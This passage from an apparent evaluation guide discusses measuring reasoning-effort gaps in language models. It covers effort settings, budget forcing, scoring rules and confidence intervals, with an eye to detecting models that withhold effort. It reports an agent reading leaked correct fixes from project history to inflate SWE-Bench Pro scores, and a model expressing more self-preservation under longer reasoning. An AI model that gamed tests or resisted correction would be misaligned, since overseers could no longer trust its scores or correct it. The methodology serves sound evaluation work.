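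Sun and colleagues describe effort in almost the opposite way, as a fixed multiplier on computation. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra effort could not help. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for agents, GPT-5.6-sol used 2.5 times as much computation on these tasks at xhigh (extra high) as at low.

The two descriptions come from different models and very different tasks. Adding two-digit numbers requires little reasoning, so a setting that lengthened traces on hard problems might have no visible effect there. The ceiling is also hard to confirm from averages. If low effort imposed a limit, the distribution of lengths should show the longest traces clustered below it and the short ones unchanged. In the GPT-OSS result, the flat accuracy on arithmetic is not evidence about the value of further reasoning, because the models did no further reasoning.

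A count of zero can be ambiguous. When Sonnet 5 returned no thinking block and zero thinking tokens on an easy test item, Moon could not tell whether thinking was off or was on but unused. A positive count on a harder item would show that thinking was on.

How a request reaches the model can also affect its answers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave models 18 dilemmas with two options, A and B, and then swapped the labels. Through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter under both labellings on 61% of the dilemmas. The share fell to 39% through the API without reasoning, and to 22% with thinking at maximum effort. Reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so effort can't explain the drop from 61% to 39%. An evaluator who ran low effort through one client and high effort through another would attribute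 a change caused by the client to the effort setting.

Missing answers can distort the comparison even more. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. DeepSeek-Reasoner had no effort setting, so the researchers defined low effort as a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens. The model usually used up this budget before answering, and 88.8% of its responses were invalid. On the few questions it did answer, its median error was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort. Low effort looked four times as accurate because of a selection effect, since the model had answered only the easier questions. Cutting off the reasoning and then prompting for an answer might have recovered many of the missing responses.

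### How much accuracy changes

Even when a higher setting produces more reasoning, the benefit can be very large or nonexistent. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports both extremes for one model on one kind of puzzle. Each puzzle describes a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order, and asks whether one named person is in front of another. GPT-5.4 answered 200 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from four names to 1,024, and a separate set with 2,048 names. A reworded version changed some statements to the form "Bob is behind Amy", which doesn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy, with mean reasoning tokens in brackets.

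| Effort setting | 4 to 1,024 names | 2,048 names | 2,048 names, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% (0) | 67.0% (0) | 67.5% (0) |
| Low | 97.7% (1,014) | 64.5% (3,623) | 53.0% (910) |
| Medium | 99.4% (1,641) | 85.0% (10,230) | 61.5% (7,412) |
| High | 99.9% (2,052) | 94.0% (15,130) | 65.0% (16,641) |

On the smaller puzzles, raising the effort setting from none to low added 20.6 points, and raising it from low to high added only 2.2. Most of the gain came from letting the model reason at all. An evaluator looking for withheld effort should be careful with a baseline of none, because a model that follows an instruction not to reason isn't withholding effort.

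The 2,048-name puzzles show that an effort label determines little about how much a model reasons or how well it scores. High effort produced about seven times as many tokens on these puzzles as on the smaller ones. Low effort produced 3,623 tokens on the original wording and 910 on the reworded version. On the reworded puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower with more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning than with none, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These puzzles also present the statements differently from the smaller ones, so length alone may not explain the results.

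Grayzel tested models as judges of mathematical proofs. Each judge saw an Olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof, and Grayzel compared its pass or fail verdict with a human expert's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at high. It agreed with the human verdicts on 84.0% of the same 200 proofs at both settings. Ten verdicts changed between settings, but the changes cancelled out. The high setting did produce more reasoning, so this result, unlike the arithmetic one, is evidence that the extra reasoning didn't improve agreement by more than a few points.

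On another sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at xhigh. The 72% was poor, since a judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5% on the sample used for Gemini. Its scores in four repeated runs at xhigh on that sample ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, so the 12-point rise is probably more than run-to-run noise.

This model's reasoning barely lengthened in Hu and Wang's tests. Checking a long proof takes more work than adding two numbers, and Grayzel's settings also covered a wider range. But Hu and Wang list only low, medium and high as settings for GPT-OSS, not the "minimal" and "xhigh" that Grayzel used. Grayzel reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, so the dose may depend on how OpenRouter or the hosting company translated those two labels. Token counts for both settings would have helped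 settle this.

Hobor and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 400 questions and found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% at every effort setting. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium, but only to 37.3% at high.

### Losing tasks at higher effort

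Averages can hide tasks that a model solves at low effort and fails at high effort. Sun and colleagues looked for such reversals with eight models and four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks tested agents, which ran each task once at each setting. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, every model failed at least one task at its highest tested setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high and failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. The researchers did not test the four proprietary models at max, a still higher setting, because of the price.

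They do not claim that higher effort lowered the probability of solving any particular task, because with one run per task, these reversals may be chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting. It will solve the task at low effort and fail it at high effort 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). With 89 such tasks, an evaluator should expect about 14 reversals even though the setting makes no difference.

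The researchers analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between the high and xhigh settings, though the researchers describe the loss rate as comparable to chance.

The same data allow a better test, although the researchers used it for a different purpose. They estimated how often a model would succeed if it tried once at its lowest setting and, after a failure, once at a high one. They also estimated its success rate with two tries at the high setting. If high effort often ruined tasks that low effort could solve reliably, one try at each setting should do better than two at the high one. It did worse for all five models. For example, the estimated success rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 59.0% with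 one try at each setting and 64.2% with two high-effort tries. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 76.8% and 79.9%. Most of the reversals therefore look like bad luck, though a few tasks could still be exceptions.

Higher effort can also change what an agent does, which makes score gains as hard to interpret as losses. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents repair real software, and the original test environment accidentally included each project's history, which contained the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access so that the agent could no longer look up the repair, it scored 59.1% at both settings, though the sample had only 44 tasks.

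For agents, reasoning tokens alone are an incomplete measure of the delivered dose, because switching off reasoning can move the work into extra turns. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning set to none and 5.4 at low. Its total cost was 4.6 times as high at none, because every call had to process the growing record of earlier steps.

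### What a sweep over settings can support

The best score across a sweep of effort settings gives a lower bound on what the model can do. The bound is valid even if the evaluator knows nothing about how the setting works, since the model did reach that accuracy. It is rough, though, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, and the evaluator may need to repeat the run to confirm it. The model's true ceiling may be well above the bound if the evaluator left out the top setting, or if the model would have gained from reasoning past the point where it stopped at max.

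Effort labels mean different things on different models. "High" is the lowest setting at which GLM-5.2 reasons at all, while the GPT-5.6 models have low and medium below it and at least xhigh above. The measured gap also depends on which setting the developer made the default. On AIME 2026, Sun and colleagues measured GPT-5.6-luna at 85.3% on medium, 94.7% on high and 96.7% on xhigh. Its default is medium, so the gap between the default and the best tested setting is 11.4 points. If OpenAI had made high the default, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 5, the gap would be 2.0 points for the same model. Ranking models by this gap would therefore mostly reflect which defaults their developers chose.

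If a model scores higher at effort settings above the default, it was capable of more than it showed at the default. But the developer chose the default, so the higher score alone is not a sign of concealment. A flat curve is harder to interpret because most effort settings, unlike budget forcing, let the model decide when to stop reasoning. A model that was deliberately holding back could do so at max as well as at low, and its curve would look like that of a model that could not improve with more reasoning.

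## Drawing the curve and estimating the gap

An evaluator who can edit the reasoning trace can set the budget directly instead of relying on effort settings, and can estimate the effort gap with a margin of error. The estimate depends on several decisions that the evaluator should make before seeing any results.

### Designing the sweep

The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and uses the same set at every budget. The model should solve some of them and fail a fair share, since otherwise no budget can make a difference. Keeping only the tasks that the model failed in a first round of free runs would create an artificial gap, because some of those failures were bad luck and the model would solve a few of the tasks on a second attempt at any budget.

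The evaluator next runs the model without forcing to measure its chosen budget and the accuracy at that budget. These free runs still need an upper limit on length, and if the limit is too low, it cuts the model off before it would have stopped. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a distilled DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters on 200 AIME problems from past years. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, 43.5% of the runs never closed their reasoning, which the researchers describe as a failure to converge. But in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same model up to 32,768 thinking tokens on the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026, and it used about 12,900 on average. Some of the runs described as failures may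 therefore only have needed more tokens. When a run reaches the limit, the evaluator knows only that the chosen budget is at least that large.

The forced budgets should lie on both sides of the length the model chooses for itself, each double the last. If a typical free run uses 4,000 tokens, the budgets are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Doubling puts most of the points where a curve of this kind usually bends. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) uses 32 evenly spaced budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens and finds the highest accuracy on 60 AIME problems at 12,000. A doubling grid would have missed that peak, because it has no point between 8,000 and 16,000. But the finer grid needs more than six times as many runs and makes it more likely that some point will be high by chance. The 4,000-token budget is a useful control because the model would have used about that many tokens anyway.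 If accuracy there is well below that of the free runs, the forcing itself is probably lowering it.

A cap counts as a dose only if the model reaches it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a test of prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, models at a medium setting used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their allowance. Raising the allowance eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, added only 0.48 to 2.10 points of accuracy. Requesting a length in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Above the chosen budget, the evaluator therefore needs a minimum as well as a cap, and can enforce one by adding "Wait" until the trace is long enough, as *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) does.

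The same token budget also changes the amount of reasoning more on some tasks than on others. Forcing 8,000 tokens doubles the reasoning on a task where the model would have used 4,000, but multiplies it by sixteen on a task where it would have used 500. If token use varies widely across tasks, an evaluator can instead set each task's budgets as multiples of its average token count in the free runs, such as half, double and four times.

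Every task should go through every budget several times, because a model that picks its tokens at random can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose there are $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each at both budgets. Let $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ be how much the true benefit of extra reasoning varies between tasks, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the noise in the benefit measured from one pair of runs. The standard error of the average benefit is then

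$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{nk}}$$

Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, so after a handful of runs it is usually better to add tasks. The plot shows each budget as one point at the mean number of tokens used, as with effort settings. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) adds a 95% interval to each point.

### Scoring unfinished answers

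Some runs will end without an answer, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count them. This choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. In the AIME runs by Oladri and colleagues, 113 of the 200 runs with no forced budget finished their reasoning, and 96.5% of those were right. The other 87 hit the limit, and the scoring program still found the right answer in 11.5% of them. The paper reports the average over all 200 runs, which is 59.5%. Counting every unfinished run as wrong would give 54.5%, and leaving unfinished runs out would give 96.5%.

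Leaving out runs that reach the budget without an answer is the worst choice for a dose-response curve, because the average at small budgets would cover mostly easy tasks. A safer rule is to insert the end-of-thinking marker whenever a run reaches its budget, ask for an answer, and count a missing or unreadable answer as wrong. Guan and colleagues do this by cutting each trace at many points, generating 16 answers from each cut, and dividing by 16 even if their program can't read some of the answers.

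The program that reads the answers can also distort the curve. Oladri and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH-500 was essentially flat from 256 tokens upwards and concluded that the first 256 tokens determine the answer. But their model scored only 62.5% on that benchmark with no forced budget, while Guan and colleagues measured 93.1% for the same model, and 81.6% even with its reasoning removed. Oladri and colleagues used a sample of 200 problems and always took the most probable next token, which may explain part of the difference. Their program also falls back on the last number in a response when it finds no clearly marked answer, and many MATH-500 answers are fractions or expressions. If the program marked a large share of correct answers wrong, more reasoning could not have recovered them, and the measured curve would be flatter than the true one.

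### Why the evaluator must assign the budget

Cutting traces short is intrusive, and waiting until the model happens to produce a short one seems to be a gentler way to study short reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with s1-32B on AIME 2024, using a method called rejection sampling. They set a length limit, then sampled answers with some randomness and discarded each trace over the limit until one fitted. The limits ran from 3,500 to 16,000 thinking tokens, and the 3,500-token limit took an average of 655 attempts per sample.

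Accuracy fell as the limit rose. The scaling value, the average slope between pairs of runs, was −35, compared with 15 for budget forcing on the same test. Taken at face value, this means longer reasoning makes the model worse, although the same model improved with longer reasoning under budget forcing.

The researchers looked at a geometry problem that the model got right with a limit of 4,000 tokens and wrong with a limit of 8,000. The model went straight to a correct approach in the short trace but kept backtracking and restarting in the long one, which used 5,923 thinking tokens. They suggest that traces tend to be short when the model is on the right track from the start, and long when it makes mistakes and then tries to repair them.

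Suppose a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, and that successful attempts take 3,000 tokens and failed ones 7,000. Keeping only traces under 4,000 tokens gives 100% accuracy, while keeping those under 8,000 gives 50%. The difference is entirely a selection effect. If the evaluator had instead cut every trace at 4,000 tokens and asked for an answer, the failing attempts would have stayed in the average, and accuracy would have been about 50% at both limits. The formulas below therefore use $b$ for the budget the evaluator assigned, not the length of the trace.

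### The gap and its margin of error

Let $A(b)$ be the model's accuracy at forced budget $b$, averaged over all tasks and runs, and $A(\text{free})$ its accuracy at the chosen budget. The effort gap is

$$G = \max_b A(b) - A(\text{free})$$

The estimated gap is negative if the model does worse at every forced budget than in the free runs, and the evaluator should report the negative value instead of rounding it up to zero.

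Five points mean more on a test where the model's best is 10% than on one where it is 90%. The relative gap allows for this by dividing by the best accuracy:

$$G_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\max_b A(b) - A(\text{free})}{\max_b A(b)}$$

The gap in accuracy is the share of the model's best measured accuracy that is missing from its free runs. The gap in tokens is the best budget minus the budget the model chose, $b^* - b_{\text{free}}$, where each is the mean number of tokens the model actually spent in that condition. Withheld reasoning can explain the gap in accuracy only if the gap in tokens is positive.

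Take an invented evaluation with 200 tasks and one run per task in each condition. The model gets 120 tasks right in free runs, using 4,000 tokens on average, and 136 right at the best forced budget, 8,000 tokens. The totals come from these four groups:

| | Right at best budget | Wrong at best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Right in free run | 112 | 8 |
| Wrong in free run | 24 | 56 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, so the gap is 8 points. The relative gap is 8/68, or 11.8%, and the gap in tokens is 4,000.

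Only the 32 tasks that changed carry information about the difference. With $r$ tasks turning right, $w$ turning wrong and $n$ tasks in all, the paired standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{r + w - \frac{(r-w)^2}{n}}$$

With 24, 8 and 200, the standard error is about 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2.6 to 13.4 points. If the evaluator tested only this one forced budget, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. An evaluator who treated the two conditions as if they used different tasks would get a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval from −1.4 to 17.4, and the same data would look inconclusive because that interval includes zero.

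With several runs per task, the evaluator can take the difference in average accuracy for each task and compute the standard error from those differences. The evaluator can also use a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Guan and colleagues use 10,000 rounds, drawing questions with replacement and then runs within each question, to account for noise from both questions and runs.

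Small benchmarks rarely give useful intervals. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two versions of their model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one scored 53.3% and the other 50.0%, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to 20.0 points. Their 6.7-point gain from forced continuation is equally uncertain. At best, forcing corrected two wrong answers without changing any right ones, and the formula above then gives an interval from about −2.3 to 15.6 points. The gain may be real, but a single run on each of 30 problems isn't enough to establish it.

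### The highest of several noisy points

In the invented example, the best budget was the one with the highest score of several, and choosing it this way inflates the gap. By luck, some budgets score above their true accuracy and others below, and picking the highest score favours those that scored above.

Suppose more reasoning makes no difference, so every forced budget has the same true accuracy as the free runs, and each measurement has an independent error of 2 points, which is about right for the example. The highest measured accuracy among five forced budgets will then exceed the true accuracy by 2.3 points on average. With ten budgets the average excess is 3.1 points, and with 32 it is about 4.1. This bias is smaller when one budget is clearly better than the rest, or when the evaluator cuts the same traces at each point, which tends to make the errors correlated.

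Guan and colleagues measured this inflation in real data. For each trace, they found the cut with the highest accuracy and subtracted the accuracy after the full trace, then averaged over six models and four groups of benchmarks. This measure is similar to the effort gap, except that they chose the best cut separately for each trace. With 16 answers per cut, the average difference was 9.03 points. When they recalculated it with 12, 8 and 4 of those answers, it rose to 9.34, 9.87 and 11.07. The models had not changed, so the increase was inflation, and the 9.03 probably contains some too. Using fewer traces per question had no such effect, because the difference is averaged over traces and the noise cancels out. Noise in the accuracy at each cut does not cancel, because picking the highest value favors cuts whose accuracy was overestimated.

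Choosing separately for each trace also makes the number larger. In the same data, full reasoning gave 72.3% accuracy. Picking the best option with the results already known gave about 73% when the choice was between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question, about 76% when it was a token cap for each question, and about 81% when it was a stopping point for each trace. The effort gap allows only one budget for the whole set of tasks, so it is more conservative and less affected by luck.

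*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that the highest-scoring budget can differ between two years of the same contest. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% with 6,000 thinking tokens, 56.7% with 8,000, 53.3% with 10,000 and 66.7% with 12,000. Its score peaked at 73.3% with 20,000 and fell to 66.7% with 24,000. On AIME 2025, it scored 53.3% with 20,000 tokens, no better than with 10,000, and its highest score was 60.0% with 24,000.

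The remedy is to choose the budget on one half of the tasks and estimate the gap on the other half. To continue the invented example, suppose 8,000 tokens does best on the first 100 tasks, where 13 go from wrong to right and 3 go from right to wrong. On the other 100, 11 go from wrong to right and 5 go from right to wrong, so the estimated gap is 6 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 13.8. This estimate avoids the selection bias but is less precise because it uses half the data.

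The evaluator can recover much of the precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. If 8,000 tokens is the best budget in both halves, the average is again 8 points, and the agreement is some reassurance that the choice wasn't luck. All runs of a task must stay in the same half, or the choice and the estimate will share that task's quirks. The method tends to underestimate the gap, because the budget chosen on one half may not be the best one overall. For a claim that a model withheld effort, an underestimate is better than an overestimate.

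### Fitting a curve

A fitted curve can smooth out noise and show whether the sweep went far enough, but each formula brings its own assumption about a ceiling. A saturating curve levels off towards one:

$$A(b) = A_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-b/t}\right)$$

$A_{\max}$ is the accuracy the model approaches with unlimited reasoning, and $t$ sets how quickly accuracy rises. Accuracy reaches 63% of $A_{\max}$ at $b = t$ and 95% at $b = 3t$.

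A log-linear curve has no ceiling. It adds the same number of points, $c$, each time the budget doubles:

$$A(b) = a + c\log_2 b$$

This can describe a limited range well, but it must fail eventually because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If $c$ is positive, its best budget is also always the largest one tested.

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) includes a sweep that tests both. It reports the accuracy of a vision-language model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, at five budgets, each double the last. The table compares these results with least-squares fits of the two curves and of a saturating curve that starts from a floor instead of zero. All values are percentages.

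| Thinking budget | Measured | Saturating | Saturating from a floor | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 61.6 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| 2K | 67.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 4K | 72.3 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| 8K | 75.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| 16K | 76.0 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| 32K | not tested | 73.8 | 76.3 | 81.5 |

The simple saturating curve puts the ceiling at 73.8%, although the model scored higher than that twice. The curve has to start at zero, so fitting the first measurement makes it level off too soon. The log-linear curve assumes a constant gain per doubling, but the measured gains shrink from 6.1 percentage points to 0.8. The curve with a floor, $A(b) = 76.3 - 21.0\,e^{-b/2500}$, comes within one percentage point of every measurement, though a curve with three free parameters should fit five measurements well. At 32,000 tokens, the two better-fitting curves differ by five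 percentage points, and measurements in the tested range can't show which is right.

The same model scored 68.9% in its no-thinking mode, above its results at both 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The curve with a floor would put it at 55.3% with no reasoning. Answering directly is a different process from reaching a limit partway through reasoning, so the no-thinking result doesn't belong on the curve as its zero point.

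Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, argue for an S-shaped curve. They capped a model's output at a series of lengths, fitted five formulas and checked each against data left out of the fit. S-shaped formulas beat a power law, which rises most steeply at the very start. The best was the Hill function, which pharmacologists also use for dose-response curves:

$$A(b) = A_{\max}\,\frac{b^{\kappa}}{b^{\kappa} + g_0^{\kappa}}$$

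Accuracy is half of its ceiling at $b = g_0$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the rise steeper. If a task succeeds only when its whole solution fits within the budget, $g_0$ is the median solution length. In that case, accuracy stays near zero until the budget is large enough for the shortest solutions, then climbs as more of them fit.

All these curves can only rise or level off. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by noting that a longer allowance can always reproduce a shorter chain of reasoning. That is true of a cap, because the model can still stop where it would have stopped before, but not of forced continuation. A single curve fitted to both capped and forced-continuation runs can therefore hide a real fall in accuracy beyond the chosen budget.

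The average curve can also be smoother than the curve for any single task. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) models each question separately, with no benefit from reasoning until a threshold, then a surge, then diminishing returns. Averaging over hundreds of questions with different thresholds produces a gentle slope. In the invented example, the 8-point gap came from 24 tasks that changed from wrong to right and 8 that changed from right to wrong, not from a slight improvement on every task. The evaluator would probably learn more from reading those 32 traces than from the fitted curve.

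The gap should be calculated from measured points, and the curve used to check whether the sweep covered a wide enough range of budgets. If the last doubling of the budget added about as much accuracy as the one before, the best budget probably lies beyond the sweep, which would make the measured gap too small.

### More attempts instead of a longer one

$A_{\max}$ is a ceiling for a single long trace. The model may score higher when the evaluator divides the same number of tokens among several attempts. Iacobacci and colleagues compared the two methods, giving each a nominal total of 24,000 thinking tokens. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% in one run. It scored 80.0% with three separate attempts and a fourth call to combine them into one answer, at 6,000 tokens each. On AIME 2025, the scores were 60.0% and 73.3%. Across both contests, the model solved 38 of 60 problems with single runs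 and 46 with divided tokens.

The advantage depended on the model and on how it combined the attempts. A majority vote over three attempts of 8,000 tokens gave Qwen3-8B 63.3% on AIME 2024, slightly below the single run. A distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters scored 40.0% on the same test, both in a single run and with the combined answer. The comparison also isn't perfectly even. The researchers enforced each budget as a minimum by adding "Wait", so four calls may have used more than 24,000 tokens in total. They also sampled the separate attempts with more randomness than the single run.

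One way to express such a difference is to fix the number of tokens and compare scores. At 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% in one run and 70.0% by a vote of three, a difference of one problem. The other way is to fix the score and compare tokens. The single run needed 20,000 tokens to reach 70%, while the vote needed only 12,000. Where a curve is nearly flat, a trivial difference in score can correspond to a large difference in tokens, so reporting only one of the two can easily mislead readers.

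Measuring the tokens used to reach a fixed score has another weakness, because the model may never reach that score. Oladri and colleagues define a minimum sufficient budget as the smallest budget at which the model gets at least 95% of its unforced accuracy and stays at or above that level at all higher budgets. On GSM8K it was 256 tokens, with an interval from 256 to 512. On MATH-500 it was also 256, but the interval ran to 4,096 and covered every budget they had forced. On AIME, no budget met the condition. For estimating danger, the score at a stated number of tokens is more dependable, provided the evaluator also states how the model used them.

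A single trace also eventually fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. When Muennighoff and colleagues asked s1-32B to reason in up to 512 steps, its response overflowed the window on 12 of 30 problems and accuracy dropped sharply. They got better results from a tree search, in which a second model scores partial solutions and the search continues from the promising ones. Their token counts leave out the second model's work, so the search used more compute than they reported.

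Voting and search don't change the formula for the effort gap. A free run is one trace, so it should be compared with one trace at another budget. Adding the gain from voting or search would count the evaluator's help as effort the model had withheld. But a model with no effort gap can still be capable of much more than its free runs show, so an evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get from it should also report the best score from any method and the total number of tokens used.

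## Why accuracy can fall as the budget grows

The curves fitted in the previous section can only rise or level off, but measured accuracy sometimes falls at large budgets. If it falls beyond the budget the model chose, more reasoning would have produced fewer correct answers, so stopping early was a good choice and the model withheld nothing useful. A single large budget is therefore a poor test. A model may be more accurate with twice as much reasoning but less accurate with sixteen times as much, and an evaluator who tries only the larger amount will miss the improvement.

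Researchers use "overthinking" to describe a model that keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped being useful. Some mean that the model wastes tokens, and others mean that it abandons a correct answer. "Inverse scaling" first described tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, but it now also covers tasks on which models do worse with longer reasoning. Both are hard to establish, because accuracy can fall as the budget grows even when no reasoning trace has abandoned a correct answer.

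### Falls under forced budgets

*Does Thinking More always Help?* reports the largest fall. It tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. One set of runs varied how many times the model was made to continue with "Wait". Another set every trace to the same length, which ranged from 256 to 16,384 tokens across runs. Accuracy fell at large budgets in both. With repeated "Wait"s on GSM8K, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The test had 1,320 questions, so a 17-point drop is too large to be chance.

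The researchers attribute this shape to variance. In their simplified picture, a model's possible answers form a bell curve along a line, and the reward forms another one around the right answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the two centres, $\sigma_a$ the spread of the answers and $\sigma_r$ the width of the reward. The expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_r^2)}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_r^2)}\right)$$

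This grows with $\sigma_a$ until $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_r^2$ equals $d^2$, and shrinks after that. If a model's typical answer is wrong, spreading its answers out helps at first because some of them reach the right region. With too much spread, few of them land there. On this account, adding "Wait" mostly scatters the model's answers, and the early gain doesn't reflect better reasoning.

To test this, the researchers sampled several answers from the smallest model after each "Wait". The entropy of the answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose steeply where accuracy fell. That fits the account, but answers would become more varied whatever caused the drop in accuracy. The GSM8K model had written more than fourteen times as much text at its lowest accuracy as at its highest, and too many "Wait"s are known to produce repetitive text.

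*When More Thinking Hurts* reports much smaller declines for two 32-billion-parameter models tested across a range of forced budgets. The results look more like a plateau than a fall. On the 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to a peak of 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a loss of about half a problem. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, s1-32B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.8%, or about one problem. On GPQA Diamond, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell 2.5 points between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens, or five of 198 questions.

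The paper also reports that changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right near 7,000 tokens. The researchers say they counted, for each starting budget, every change between that budget and 16,000 tokens. Starting at 8,000 tokens, they report 43 changes to a right answer and 61 to a wrong one. A net loss of 18 correct answers on 60 problems would lower accuracy by 30 points, but reported accuracy rises slightly over that range, from 53.8% to 54.9%. The number of changes to a wrong answer also grows with the starting budget, from 31 to 83, which can't happen if each count includes all later changes. The crossover at 7,000 tokens is therefore not reliable evidence.

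The paper's analysis of individual traces is more useful. It covers 80 cases in which the DeepSeek model lost a correct answer on AIME. In 54 of them, the model reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16 it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in 10 its reasoning deteriorated, for example into repetition, without a clear error. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it suspected it had overcounted and had changed the answer to 198. So models do lose correct answers under forcing, though the evaluator's "Wait" may have prompted some of the doubt.

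### Tasks on which longer reasoning misleads

Prompting a model to reason longer, without blocking its stops, produces a fall on some tasks but not on ordinary arithmetic. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports that models stayed accurate with extended reasoning on GSM8K and three similar benchmarks. The severe drop on GSM8K under repeated "Wait"s is therefore probably due to the forcing, or to its extreme length, and not to grade-school mathematics. The researchers had to construct new tasks to find a fall:

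- *Counting with distractors.* The model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probabilities or snippets of Python code, and has to say how many fruits it has. The answer to every question is two.
- *Regression with spurious features.* The model predicts a student's grade from several facts, some of which look relevant but are poor predictors.
- *Deduction with many constraints.* The model works through a long list of clues about people in a row and finds one person's position.

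They also used existing questions about safety-related attitudes, on which Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

On the counting questions with irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with its thinking switched off, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew. With Python distractors, it fell to about 80%. In the reasoning traces, the model focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details, which may explain the drop. On the grades task, longer reasoning moved models from sensible initial assumptions to plausible but wrong predictors, and a few worked examples largely corrected this. On the deduction puzzles, all the models did worse with extended reasoning. But OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the Python version of the counting questions when the researchers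 controlled its budget, so the same distractors don't mislead every model.

The researchers tested the effect of length in two ways. In the controlled runs, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" together with a token budget or effort level, and averaged the results over all questions at each requested amount. In the natural runs, they didn't mention a budget. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shortest with the longest. In the natural runs with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest responses to 30% among its longest, but it showed no such pattern in the controlled runs.

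A selection effect could produce this decline, because the longest responses may be attempts that had already gone wrong. They don't come disproportionately from harder questions, since every question appears at every rank.

The controlled runs have a different weakness, because telling a model to "think harder" may also suggest that an easy question hides a trick. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both kinds of run, so it is the most convincing case. A model that answered these questions immediately would be making a good choice. However, the researchers designed the tasks to produce this result, so the runs show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does.

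### Passing through the right answer

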